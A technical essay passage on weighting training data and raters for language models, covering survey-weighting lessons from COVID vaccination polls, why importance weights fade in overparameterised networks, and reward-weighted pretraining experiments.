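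| Method | Weight of each of the two raters | Their share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match group only | 4 | 0.8% | 679 |
| Match both totals, additive, no weight above 5 | 5 | 1.0% | 509 |
| Match both totals, additive | 6.2 | 1.2% | 510 |
| Match both totals, raking | 15.5 | 3.1% | 466 |
| Match every combination | 30 | 6.0% | 316 |

The three middle rows all give the group exactly 20% of the weight and people over 60 exactly 30%. Trimming the raked weights to a maximum of 5 afterwards would leave the group with 18%. A limit below 4 has no solution, because 50 raters can't reach a total of 200 at less than 4 each.

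The limited weights are less safe than they look, because they give older members of the group 1% of the influence when those members make up 6% of the public. Younger members supply nearly all of the group's 20%. This does no harm if older and younger members rate answers alike. If they don't, the estimate is biased, and the developer can't detect the bias from the matched totals. A weight of 30 avoids that bias but relies on two people's opinions to represent the older members. Whichever method the developer uses, they need to recruit more older members of the group.

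### Whose totals to match

Real rater pools are skewed in many ways at once. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers, and recorded each person's background. Part of the dataset consists of British and American samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers acknowledged that these samples skew the full dataset towards two Western countries. Participants were also disproportionately white and educated, and all spoke English.

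Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adjusted the PRISM raters to resemble US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. Their algorithm assigned probabilities to panels of 145 raters, each panel close to the US figures, so that the rater least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible. They trained one set of models on the preferences of a single panel drawn this way, and another on those of all 1,394 raters, each weighted by their chance of selection. The lottery works like calibration with an upper limit on the weights. The chances of selection average about 10% and can't exceed 100%, so no rater can have more than 9.6 times the average weight.

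The researchers tested the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the judge for the test. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the one trained on weighted preferences beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons. The model trained on the single panel beat the unweighted one in 61.8%.

These gains are hard to attribute to demographics alone. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, the panel's training loss equals the weighted loss, so both approaches target the same population. The panel's larger gain may come from which 145 people were drawn. It could also come from repetition, since training went through the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times and the full set only twice, although the ranking held when the researchers shortened the panel's training. The two-point gain from weighting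 could also have come from evening out the influence of raters who supplied many comparisons and raters who supplied few, which the unweighted version did not do.

Matching US totals favours views common among Americans and among people elsewhere who resemble them demographically. Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A religious, married, retired Briton could fill an American quota without sharing American views on guns or health care. Sana and colleagues call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

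Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, reweighted groups without using population totals. Their method raises a group's weight when the model predicts that group's preferences badly. For each example from a group, it multiplies the group's weight by an exponential of the loss, corrected for the group's size, then rescales all the groups' weights to sum to 1. They tested it on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between the best and worst results.

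Judging by the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two that gained weight during training were Egypt and Japan. They had more data (570 and 712 records) than India (376) or China (309), so weighting each country by the inverse of its data size, a common remedy for imbalance, would have lowered their weights. Weighting by population would have given most of the weight to India and China. The worst-group rule gives more weight to the group the model currently fits worst, however small, and Ramesh and colleagues note that this may lower average performance.

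*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers from the comparisons themselves which mixes of rater groups could have produced them, then aligns the model in proportion to those groups. This needs no demographic records, but the inferred shares describe the raters, so the method does not correct a skewed rater pool.

Even a developer who has chosen to match one country's public must choose among its official totals. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million computer-generated profiles of South Koreans, the kind of data researchers use to make language models imitate survey respondents. They compared the mix of sex, age and province with several official counts. Subgroup shares differed by at most 1.8 percentage points from the resident register of April 2026, and by at most 0.6 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals.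 The register includes Koreans living abroad. Both counts leave out about 1.9 million adult foreign residents, so matching either one gives them no weight. The dataset is so large that all 204 combinations of sex, age and province contained profiles, and neither raking nor cell weighting produced extreme weights. Song and Hong stress that matching demographics is necessary but not sufficient for valid answers.

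Weighting raters, like weighting for nonresponse, removes bias only if the chosen traits predict the ratings. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated two equally common types of people, one quicker than the other to call a tweet offensive. They trained one classifier on six ratings per tweet from the tolerant type and three from the sensitive type, and another on the same ratings with the three duplicated. The second classifier's predicted probabilities were about as close to the population's judgements as those of a classifier trained on balanced ratings. Duplication did not clearly help with hate speech, which raters reported much less often. The simulation's types explained every systematic disagreement, and the researchers knew everyone's type. In real data, the trait that explains disagreement may not have been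 recorded.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

In early 2021 several surveys tracked how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Unusually for opinion research, the true figure was available, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used those counts to check three surveys.

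The Delphi–Facebook survey, run with Carnegie Mellon University, invited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text and email and received about 75,000 responses per round. The polling company Ipsos, working with the news site Axios, surveyed about 1,000 members of a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses. In May, according to Harvard (2021), Delphi–Facebook's estimate of vaccine uptake was 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53%.

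| | Delphi–Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per week or round | 250,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Design effect from weighting | 1.4–1.5 | 4.4–4.8 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Effective sample size by Kish's formula | about 170,000 | about 16,000 | about 870 |
| Error in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Size of a random sample with a typical error that large | about 9 | about 13 | about 140 |

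By the usual formula, the Facebook survey had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but its estimate was 17 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The CDC's counts are imperfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would have been at least 14 points.

All three surveys used weights. Delphi–Facebook's weights covered age, gender and state but not education or race, and after weighting, people without a college degree were still underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. In late March, Household Pulse recorded vaccination rates ranging from 39% among people with no more than a high-school education to 67% among those with postgraduate degrees. Applying these rates to the Facebook sample suggests that weighting by education as well would have removed only about three points of its 11-point overestimate.

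Household Pulse did weight on education and race. People with no more than a high-school education were 14% of its raw sample and 39% after weighting, the same as their share of the public. Weighting reduced the effective sample size by more than three-quarters, and the survey's estimate of vaccine uptake was still 14 percentage points off in May 2021.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of Axios–Ipsos using only Facebook's age and gender variables. Its overestimate grew by one point, to two, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. So Axios–Ipsos was more accurate mostly because of how it recruited people. The panel gave tablets and internet access to members who were offline at home. These people made up 1% of the sample, and dropping them raised the estimate by half a point.

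The researchers suspect that politics and rural residence account for some of the remaining bias, since both correlate with vaccination. This explanation is plausible but untested. Neither large survey asked about party preference, which US census agencies are not allowed to ask about, and neither weighted on geography below the state level.

Surveys in other countries were also inaccurate. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a weighted Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, compared with 14% in a designed survey with 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most overestimated uptake, but seven of the eight earliest underestimated it, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct such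 a bias. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC figure.

### Why size and weights did not help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, a co-author of the US study, had published a formula in 2018 that splits a survey's error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of responses and σ the standard deviation of the true answers across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between whether the survey records a person's answer (1 if it does, 0 if not) and the answer itself. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any sample, however people entered it. For a weighted estimate, n becomes Kish's effective sample size, and each respondent's weight replaces the 1.

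For Delphi–Facebook in mid-May, N was about 255 million adults and the effective sample size was about 172,000, so the square-root term is 38. With σ at 0.5 and an error of 0.17, ρ is about 0.009. This correlation is small, but it is roughly 140 times larger than under random sampling, which keeps ρ near 1/√N, or 0.00006, and so cancels the effect of population size.

Ordinary behaviour can produce a correlation of 0.009. Moving the vaccinated share from 53% to 70% roughly doubles the odds, from 53:47 to 70:30. After weighting, vaccinated adults were in effect about twice as likely to be in the survey as unvaccinated ones. Their greater willingness to respond acted like a hidden weight of 2, changing the odds just as a weight of 2 set deliberately by a developer would.

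Sending more invitations does not change this ratio. If twice as many people of both kinds answer, the estimate stays at 70% and only the margin of error shrinks. Even if ρ stayed at 0.009 as the survey grew, reducing the error to one point would take an effective sample of about 42 million adults, or one in six. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data make a biased estimate look more certain without correcting the bias.

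Weighting on education fails for a related reason. If 40% of an education group is vaccinated, and its vaccinated members are twice as likely to answer, the survey finds that 57% of the group is vaccinated. Giving the group its correct share of the total weight doesn't change the 57%, because every member's weight is multiplied by the same factor. Weighting also lowers the effective sample size, so it improves the estimate in Meng's formula only when ρ falls by a larger factor than the square-root term rises.

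A known population total for the missing trait would solve the problem directly. From June 2021, another poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weighted its respondents to match the CDC's vaccination count, so its error on that question was zero by design. The poll could then no longer measure vaccination, though its answers to related questions may have improved.

### Text without a census

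Like the Facebook survey, web text is plentiful and comes from people who chose to contribute. Developers can count documents by properties such as language, date and topic, and could reweight them to match outside totals, such as the number of speakers of each language. Within each language, the text would still overrepresent the people who publish most. Opinion surveys measure some of what people value, but they cover a limited list of questions and have selection problems of their own, and no source gives totals for every value that documents express. Meng's formula can't supply the missing totals, because computing ρ requires the true average.

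This is a problem for developers who want a model to reflect a public's values. Developers who choose the values themselves don't need population totals, and some use a small set of trusted examples instead.

Suppose 10% of a public holds some view, and each of them writes five times as much about the subject as anyone else. The view then fills 36% of the text, and collecting ten times as many pages leaves it at 36%. A developer who knew the true figure could correct the share by giving those documents a weight of one-fifth. A developer who only suspects an excess might halve their weight, which lowers the share to 22%. That is still more than double the true share, and no known total would reveal the remaining excess.

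## Byrd and Lipton's classifiers, where weights lost their effect

The calculations so far assume that training minimizes the weighted loss, so changing a weight changes the finished model by a predictable amount. This assumption can fail for neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image and text classifiers with weights as uneven as 256 to 1. The weights affected the classifiers early in training but made little difference by the end.

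### Cats against dogs

In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, to tell cats from dogs. They used 5,000 images of each animal from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats, and repeated each one with nine random starting points. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

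They then counted how many test images each network classified as dogs. Early in training, the count varied with the weights. By the end, it had no clear relation to them, whether the images showed cats and dogs, the eight classes missing from training, or random noise. Accuracy was between 80% and 85% under every weighting.

Even a huge change in the weights affected the labels of individual images about as little as a new random start did. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starts. The comparison slightly understates the effect of the weights, because the 82% figure uses the majority vote of nine networks per weighting, which averages out random differences.

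Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, so they could see whether this held for text. Under the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In all the experiments, the differences between weightings began to shrink long after the networks had classified every training example correctly.

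This loss of effect can mislead a developer who weights data to match a target distribution. In a ten-class experiment, Byrd and Lipton gave one class a different weight in both the training loss and the test score, as if that class were more or less common in the target population. Weighted training improved the score at first, but the benefit faded. Some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, whereas an earlier study that found such weights useful stopped training after 10.

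### Why a large weight fades

A classifier's margin on a training example is its score in favour of the correct label, measured as the logarithm of the odds it gives that label. The loss at margin m is log(1 + e^−m), which is close to e^−m once m exceeds a few units. A weight w then gives

w × e^−m = e^−(m − log w),

so the weighted example has the same loss as an ordinary one whose margin is smaller by log w. For a weight of 256, the shift is about 5.5.

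Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up all its scores by the same factor lowers the loss further. Training therefore keeps raising the margins and never reaches a minimum. A shift of 5.5, which is large next to a margin of 3, becomes small once the margin reaches 50.

The simplest case has an exact solution. Put one dog at +1 on a line and one cat at −1, and let the score for "dog" be a × position + b. Give the dog a weight of w, use the loss e^−m, start a and b at zero, and let training follow the gradient in tiny steps. The margins after training time t are

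dog: log(1 + 2wt), cat: log(1 + 2t).

A dog example with weight w has the margin that an unweighted one would reach after w times as much training. Because margins grow only with the logarithm of training time, the weighted example's margin is larger by a constant log w. The table shows the boundary between "dog" and "cat" over the course of training for a weight of 256.

| Training time | Dog's margin | Cat's margin | Boundary's shift from the midpoint toward the cat |
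|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 70% of the way |
| 100 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1 | 14.5 | 16% |

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear classifiers. Whatever the weights, training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Copying or weighting examples doesn't move that boundary, because it depends only on where they are. After t training steps, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/log t. But training gets there sooner when the larger weights fall on the examples closest to the boundary.

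This theory is better at explaining why weights lose their effect than how quickly they lose it. Byrd and Lipton's 1,000 epochs, at their learning rate, correspond to a training time of about 62,500. In the two-animal example, the boundary would still be 19% of the way toward the cat at that point, yet the weights had hardly any visible effect on their networks.

### When the data contain contradictions

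The argument applies only when the model can fit the data perfectly. If the same photograph appears twice, once labelled "dog" with weight w and once labelled "cat" with weight 1, no classifier can get both right. The margins stop growing, and the fitted odds of "dog" stay at w to 1. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate.

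*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo and Truong, 2025), a replication, shows both outcomes on one dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, could not separate the crescents, and weights of 10 to 1 changed its final boundary. A small neural network separated them completely, and its final predictions were much the same under every weighting.

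Wrong labels do not always create contradictions, though. Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. Under the tilting formula from the first section, any weight above 19 on the "dog" label should then make "dog" more likely than "cat" for a typical cat picture, because 5 × 19 = 95. The weights still had little effect. Each photograph appeared with only one label, so the network could memorise that label regardless of the labels on similar photographs.

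### What restored the effect

L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which stops the margins from growing without limit. It restored some of the weights' effect, but that effect then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights. In the two-animal example, holding the average margin at 5 would leave the boundary 55% of the way toward the cat, and holding it at 10 would leave it at 28%. Byrd and Lipton asked how to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting, but did not have an answer.

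Dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Unlike L2 regularisation, it doesn't penalise large parameters, though developers often use the two interchangeably. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, preserved some effect. A residual network, a deeper kind of image classifier, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation but not without it. The reason is unclear, because the parameters of the network's last layer grew large even with batch normalisation.

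Subsampling, or removing some examples of one class, had a lasting effect. The networks assigned more images to the class that kept all its examples, and weighting the loss to compensate did not rebalance their predictions. The margin argument explains the difference, because deleting an example removes its limit on where the boundary can end up, while reducing its weight to 1/256 does not.

Vo and Truong's replication on cats and dogs used 500 epochs and weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, the networks trained with different weights were classifying the same share of images as dogs. L2 regularisation again restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Weighting also failed to correct class imbalances of up to 16:1, even with L2 regularisation.

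### Weights that change during training

Developers often adjust weights during training. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, raised the weight of the country whose answers the model predicted worst. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to such methods in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.

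Their argument is clearest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each example's input to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. Only one of the parameter settings that training can reach this way fits every example. Any weighting that brings the error to zero therefore ends at that setting, though it may take a different path. In a test on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, unweighted training, fixed weights and worst-group weights all arrived at the same parameters.

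A weak L2 penalty did not change that outcome. A penalty 100 times stronger did, but the models no longer fitted the six digits exactly. Zhai and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, also, a penalty makes weighting matter only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

The proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks that train for a very long time, and they require every weight to settle at a value above zero. They do not cover early stopping, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. Zhai and colleagues also suggest avoiding the result by replacing the exponential e^−m with a power such as 1/m³. A weight then multiplies the margin instead of shifting it. In the two-animal example, a weight of 256 would push the dog's margin towards four times the cat's, however large both became.

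### Rare groups

Developers often use weights to improve a model's accuracy on a group with few examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. They weighted the data so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. A small network that could not fit all the training data had an error of 25.6% on the group it classified least accurately. Large networks that fitted all the data had a worst-group error above 60%.

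The researchers' explanation is that a large network can use gender as an easy clue to hair colour for most people in these photographs and memorise the few blond men who don't fit. Weighting increases the penalty for mistakes on those men, but the network makes none in training once it has memorised them. Removing photographs until all four groups were the same size left 3.4% of the data and reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%. With fewer ordinary examples, relying on gender no longer greatly reduced how much the network had to memorise.

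Weights can still help when training stops early or uses a strong penalty. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) searched for the best penalty and stopping point for each method. On the celebrity photographs, drawing all groups equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3%. The same approach lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8% on a task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The smallest of the six groups had 1,521 of 206,175 examples, so equal sampling gave each of them a weight of about 23. The researchers suspected that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

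LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect can also wear off in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic online comments, with one class 7.85 times as common as the other. Whether they weighted the rarer class more heavily in the loss or sampled it more often, accuracy on the worst group collapsed over a long training run to no better than without balancing. They attributed this to overfitting on the smallest group. Stopping training at a well-chosen point seemed to limit the drop.

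### Weights on contexts and weights on answers

Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by their label, the answer the model has to give. Developers can also weight by context alone, such as language or topic. Such weights are appropriate for what Kimura and Hino describe as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs differs between training and use but the right answer to each input stays the same.

Most document weights do some of both. Let p(y|x) be the share of answer y in context x, as before, and define the context's average weight as

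W(x) = Σ p(y|x) w(x,y).

The weighted loss then splits into two parts. W(x) determines how much the context counts compared with other contexts, and w(x,y)/W(x) determines how the answers within that context shift. In the table, aligned answers have a weight of 3 and all others have a weight of 1.

| Aligned share in the data | Average weight of the context | Aligned share in the ideal model |
|---|---|---|
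| 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 25% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 67% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 96% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 100% |

The same weight therefore gives the most emphasis to contexts where nearly every answer is already aligned and there is little left to change.

As the first section noted, such emphasis matters only when a model can't fit every context well. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* has the model attempt each question several times and weights the question by the share of attempts that fail. This directs training toward the questions the model gets wrong, but the weights are noisy. With eight attempts, a question that the model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting a weight of zero.

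Vo and Truong tested weights of this kind on networks that sorted images of cats, dogs, cars and trucks into animals and vehicles. They found negligible gains, but all their models scored about 50% on new images, no better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence about the weights.

### Does the result carry over to language models?

Reweighting is one of the most prominent ways of optimising training data for language models, according to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026). Whether the weights last depends on how closely a model fits its training text. Each step raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to

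w × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.99, a weight of 30 produces a push of 0.3, the same as for an unweighted token at p = 0.70. At p = 0.9999 the push is only 0.003, so the token has almost no influence despite its weight.

In pretraining, a model trains on most of its text about once, and many different words can reasonably follow the same opening. Its loss therefore stays well above zero, and the weights should keep their effect. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to examples with a higher loss. Sow and colleagues found that this method sped up training and improved the finished model.

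In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a more detailed test on translation models, combining 600,000 English–Romanian examples with at least 40 million in French or Czech. Multiplying the Romanian loss eventually reached the same validation loss as drawing Romanian examples more often, but took longer because its gradients were noisier. In a test with eight languages, the researchers drew rare languages much more often for the first half of training and in natural proportions afterwards. Compared with natural proportions throughout, this raised translation quality by 3.1 BLEU points for the rarest languages and lowered it by 0.2 for the most common ones. The weights depended only on the language, so they helped because the model had not yet learned the rare languages well.

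Fine-tuning for many epochs on a small dataset is closer to Byrd and Lipton's experiments. But extreme weights lost their effect on BERT only after more than 100 epochs, so they would normally still matter at the end of a three- or four-epoch run.

Recent work on fine-tuning language models also finds that the choice of weights affects the result. *PriFT* (2026) compared ways of weighting individual tokens by how probable a model finds them. Weights based on the original pretrained model worked better than weights based on the model in training, which drifted quickly in the early steps. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on just 2,000 examples before computing the weights substantially reduced performance. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) tested weights for training a model to forget selected material. Giving more weight to the tokens that carry the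 key information made the forgetting more complete, while a scheme that generally gave less weight to improbable tokens preserved more of the model's other knowledge. Neither paper measured how long a fixed weight keeps its effect as training continues.

The effect of weighting on a model's values depends largely on whether the unwanted answers share a prompt with the wanted ones. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 answers to the same shutdown prompt, 40 of them aligned. The model can't become certain of all 100, however long it trains, so a weight of 3 on the aligned answers keeps pulling it toward giving aligned answers 67% of the time. If each answer instead follows its own differently worded prompt, a large model can memorise all 100 pairs, and the weight loses its influence as the fit improves. Deleting the 60 unwanted answers would still have an effect, because the model could no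 longer memorise them.

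## Pretraining with reward-based weights

Weights should keep their effect in pretraining, because the model has little chance to memorise its text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained small language models, weighting each sentence by how acceptable it was, and compared them with models trained using the same scores in other ways. Weighting did poorly, and the best method overall gave every sentence the same weight and marked it as good or bad.

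### One set of scores, six training methods

The researchers studied three kinds of unwanted model output: offensive language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of code. The toxicity score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence was toxic, and the other two scores were the number of violations per character. The reward R is the negative of the score, so harmless text has a reward of zero and all other text has a negative reward.

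Every model used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. One model for each task was trained in the ordinary way, while the other five methods used the scores.

The filtering method dropped documents whose average reward fell below a cut-off, then repeated the rest to fill the budget of 3.32 billion tokens. This set the weights of the dropped documents to zero and raised the weights of the others. If a filter keeps half of the text, each remaining document appears twice and has a weight of 2. The remaining documents all have the same weight, so none dominates, but the model trains on only half as much distinct text.

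Unlikelihood training used the ordinary loss on good text. On bad text it used −log(1 − p) times a constant, where p is the probability the model gives the actual token. This pushes p down, as a negative weight would, but the loss can't fall below zero.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR), a method from robotics, multiplies the loss on each sentence by

w = exp(R/β).

The constant β controls how uneven the weights are. A small β puts much more weight on high-reward data, and a very large β makes the weights nearly equal.

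Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses exp((R − V)/β) instead, where V is a running estimate of the expected reward at that point in the text. A sentence therefore gets more weight when its reward is higher than expected. If V depends only on the preceding text, subtracting it multiplies the weights of all continuations of a context by the same factor. That factor cancels out of the tilting formula, so an ideal model would give the same answers under RWR and AWR.

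Conditional training put a special token before each sentence, marking it as good or bad, and otherwise trained normally on all the data. The toxicity cut-off was a strict 0.00056. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the "good" token and blocked it from producing the "bad" one.

### Labels did best and weights did worst

The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same tools. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. The table shows the results for all the methods. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests given after fine-tuning, on which an untrained network of the same design scored 53.4.

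| Method | β for toxicity, personal information, code | Unwanted text compared with ordinary training | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | – | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | none | Least on two tasks, second least on code | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | none | Least on code, second least on at least one other task | 71.0 | 71.4 |
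| Unlikelihood | none | Much less toxicity, slightly less on the other tasks | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 1, 0.1, 1 | Slightly less | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 1, 10, 10 | Slightly less | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's output distribution was from that of a much more capable OpenAI model, GPT-3 or its code-writing relative Codex. Filtering increased this distance the most on the personal information and code tasks. RWR and AWR also produced models significantly further away than ordinary training did, with little improvement in the scores. But on a test of writing working programs, they matched or beat conditional training.

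The differences between the methods were clearer when another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output, learning from its most successful ones over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall. Unlikelihood training was the most robust for toxicity but the least robust for personal information. Every model's score for bad output was still rising after the tenth round, so none of the methods made a model safe against a persistent attacker.

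In conditional training, the score for personal information also depended on how much of pretraining the labels covered. It was 0.0013 when they covered all of pretraining, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth.

### How exponential weights use up data

An obvious suspect for the poor showing of RWR is instability, because exponential weights can become extreme very quickly. The effective sample size shows how quickly. Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let s = σ/β. The average of an exponential of a normal variable has a standard formula, which gives

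average weight = exp(μ/β + s²/2),

average squared weight = exp(2μ/β + 2s²).

In a large dataset, Kish's effective sample size divided by the actual one is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. The terms with μ cancel, leaving

effective share = exp(s² − 2s²) = exp(−s²).

The weights also raise the average reward by exactly s standard deviations, while the effective share shrinks exponentially with s².

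| s | Rise in average reward | Effective share of the data | Share of total weight on the top 1% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 standard deviations | 96% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 standard deviation | 37% | 9% |
| 2 | 2 standard deviations | 1.8% | 37% |
| 3 | 3 standard deviations | 0.012% | 75% |

A million sentences at s = 3 are worth about 123 equally weighted ones. With only 1,000 sentences, the formula gives 0.12, which is impossible because an effective sample size can't be below 1. The formula doesn't apply literally to such a small sample, because the sample usually lacks the rare sentences with the largest weights.

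### How many examples are enough

Missing large weights can make a sample look more reliable than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many examples it takes for a weighted average to come close to its true value. The answer is roughly

exp(D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the importance weight under the target distribution. With far fewer examples the estimate can fail badly, and with far more it is accurate.

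For normally distributed rewards, D is s²/2, so the required number is about 7 at s = 2, 90 at s = 3 and 270,000 at s = 5. Kish's formula gives much higher figures. At s = 3 his design effect is about 8,100, so matching the precision of 100 unweighted examples would take 810,000 weighted ones. The figures differ because the variance depends mainly on examples with rewards about 2s standard deviations above the average. At s = 3 that is six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion draws. Almost no real sample contains such an example, and most samples give a reasonable estimate without it.

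The threshold is approximate, though. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of s, so at s = 3 the figure of 90 becomes a range from about 5 to 1,800. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than the single threshold it is known for. The result also concerns only one average over the whole dataset. A language model has to learn what follows each of many contexts, and some contexts can have too few examples even when the dataset as a whole is large enough.

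Chatterjee and Diaconis also showed that the variance estimated from a sample is a poor guide to whether a weighted estimate is reliable. In one of their examples, batches of 100 fair coin tosses were reweighted to represent tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed small while the weighted estimate was still wrong, because the batches with large weights had not yet been sampled.

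They suggest requiring the largest weight divided by the sum of all weights, averaged over repeated samples, to be below a limit such as 1%. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 documents, where ten have a weight of 30, the largest weight is 2.3% of the total, so that single dataset would exceed the limit. But this check can also fail. If half of the target distribution's probability is on one document in a million, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the weights will look perfectly even.

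### What a cap on the weights does

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced AWR in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* for training simulated robots and animals. They found that the weights sometimes became so large that they "can cause gradients to explode", so they capped the weights at 20. With their β of 0.05, an example reached the cap when its reward was only 0.15 above expectation. The cap is a form of trimming applied to weights computed from rewards, whereas the better-known clipping in reinforcement learning limits how much a model's own probabilities change.

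The normal model illustrates the downside of such a cap. Assume that an average example has a weight of 1.

| s | Effective share without a cap | Effective share with a cap of 20 | Rise in average reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 0.98 standard deviations |
| 2 | 1.8% | 29% | 1.26 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.012% | 33% | 1.17 standard deviations |

The cap restores the effective sample size but loses much of the improvement. Lowering β to raise s from 2 to 3 makes the result slightly worse, because more of the good examples reach the cap and receive the same weight.

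Subtracting the expected reward for each context makes the weights less extreme without changing which continuations they favour within that context. Suppose s is 2 and three-quarters of the variance in reward comes from differences between contexts, such as one topic attracting more abuse than another. Removing those differences reduces s² from 4 to 1 and raises the effective share from 1.8% to 37%. Peng and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably without this step. In a running task, AWR reached a final score of 9,136, while their version of RWR reached 1,400. AWR also reused data from earlier rounds, so the subtraction doesn't account for the whole gap.

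### The weights in the experiment were mild

Instability from extreme weights can't explain the results of Korbak and colleagues. Their toxicity rewards lay between −1 and 0, and RWR used a β of 1, so every weight was between 0.37 and 1. The effective share is therefore at least 79%, no matter how the rewards are distributed within that range. The normal model doesn't fit these rewards because they have an upper limit and most ordinary sentences score close to it.

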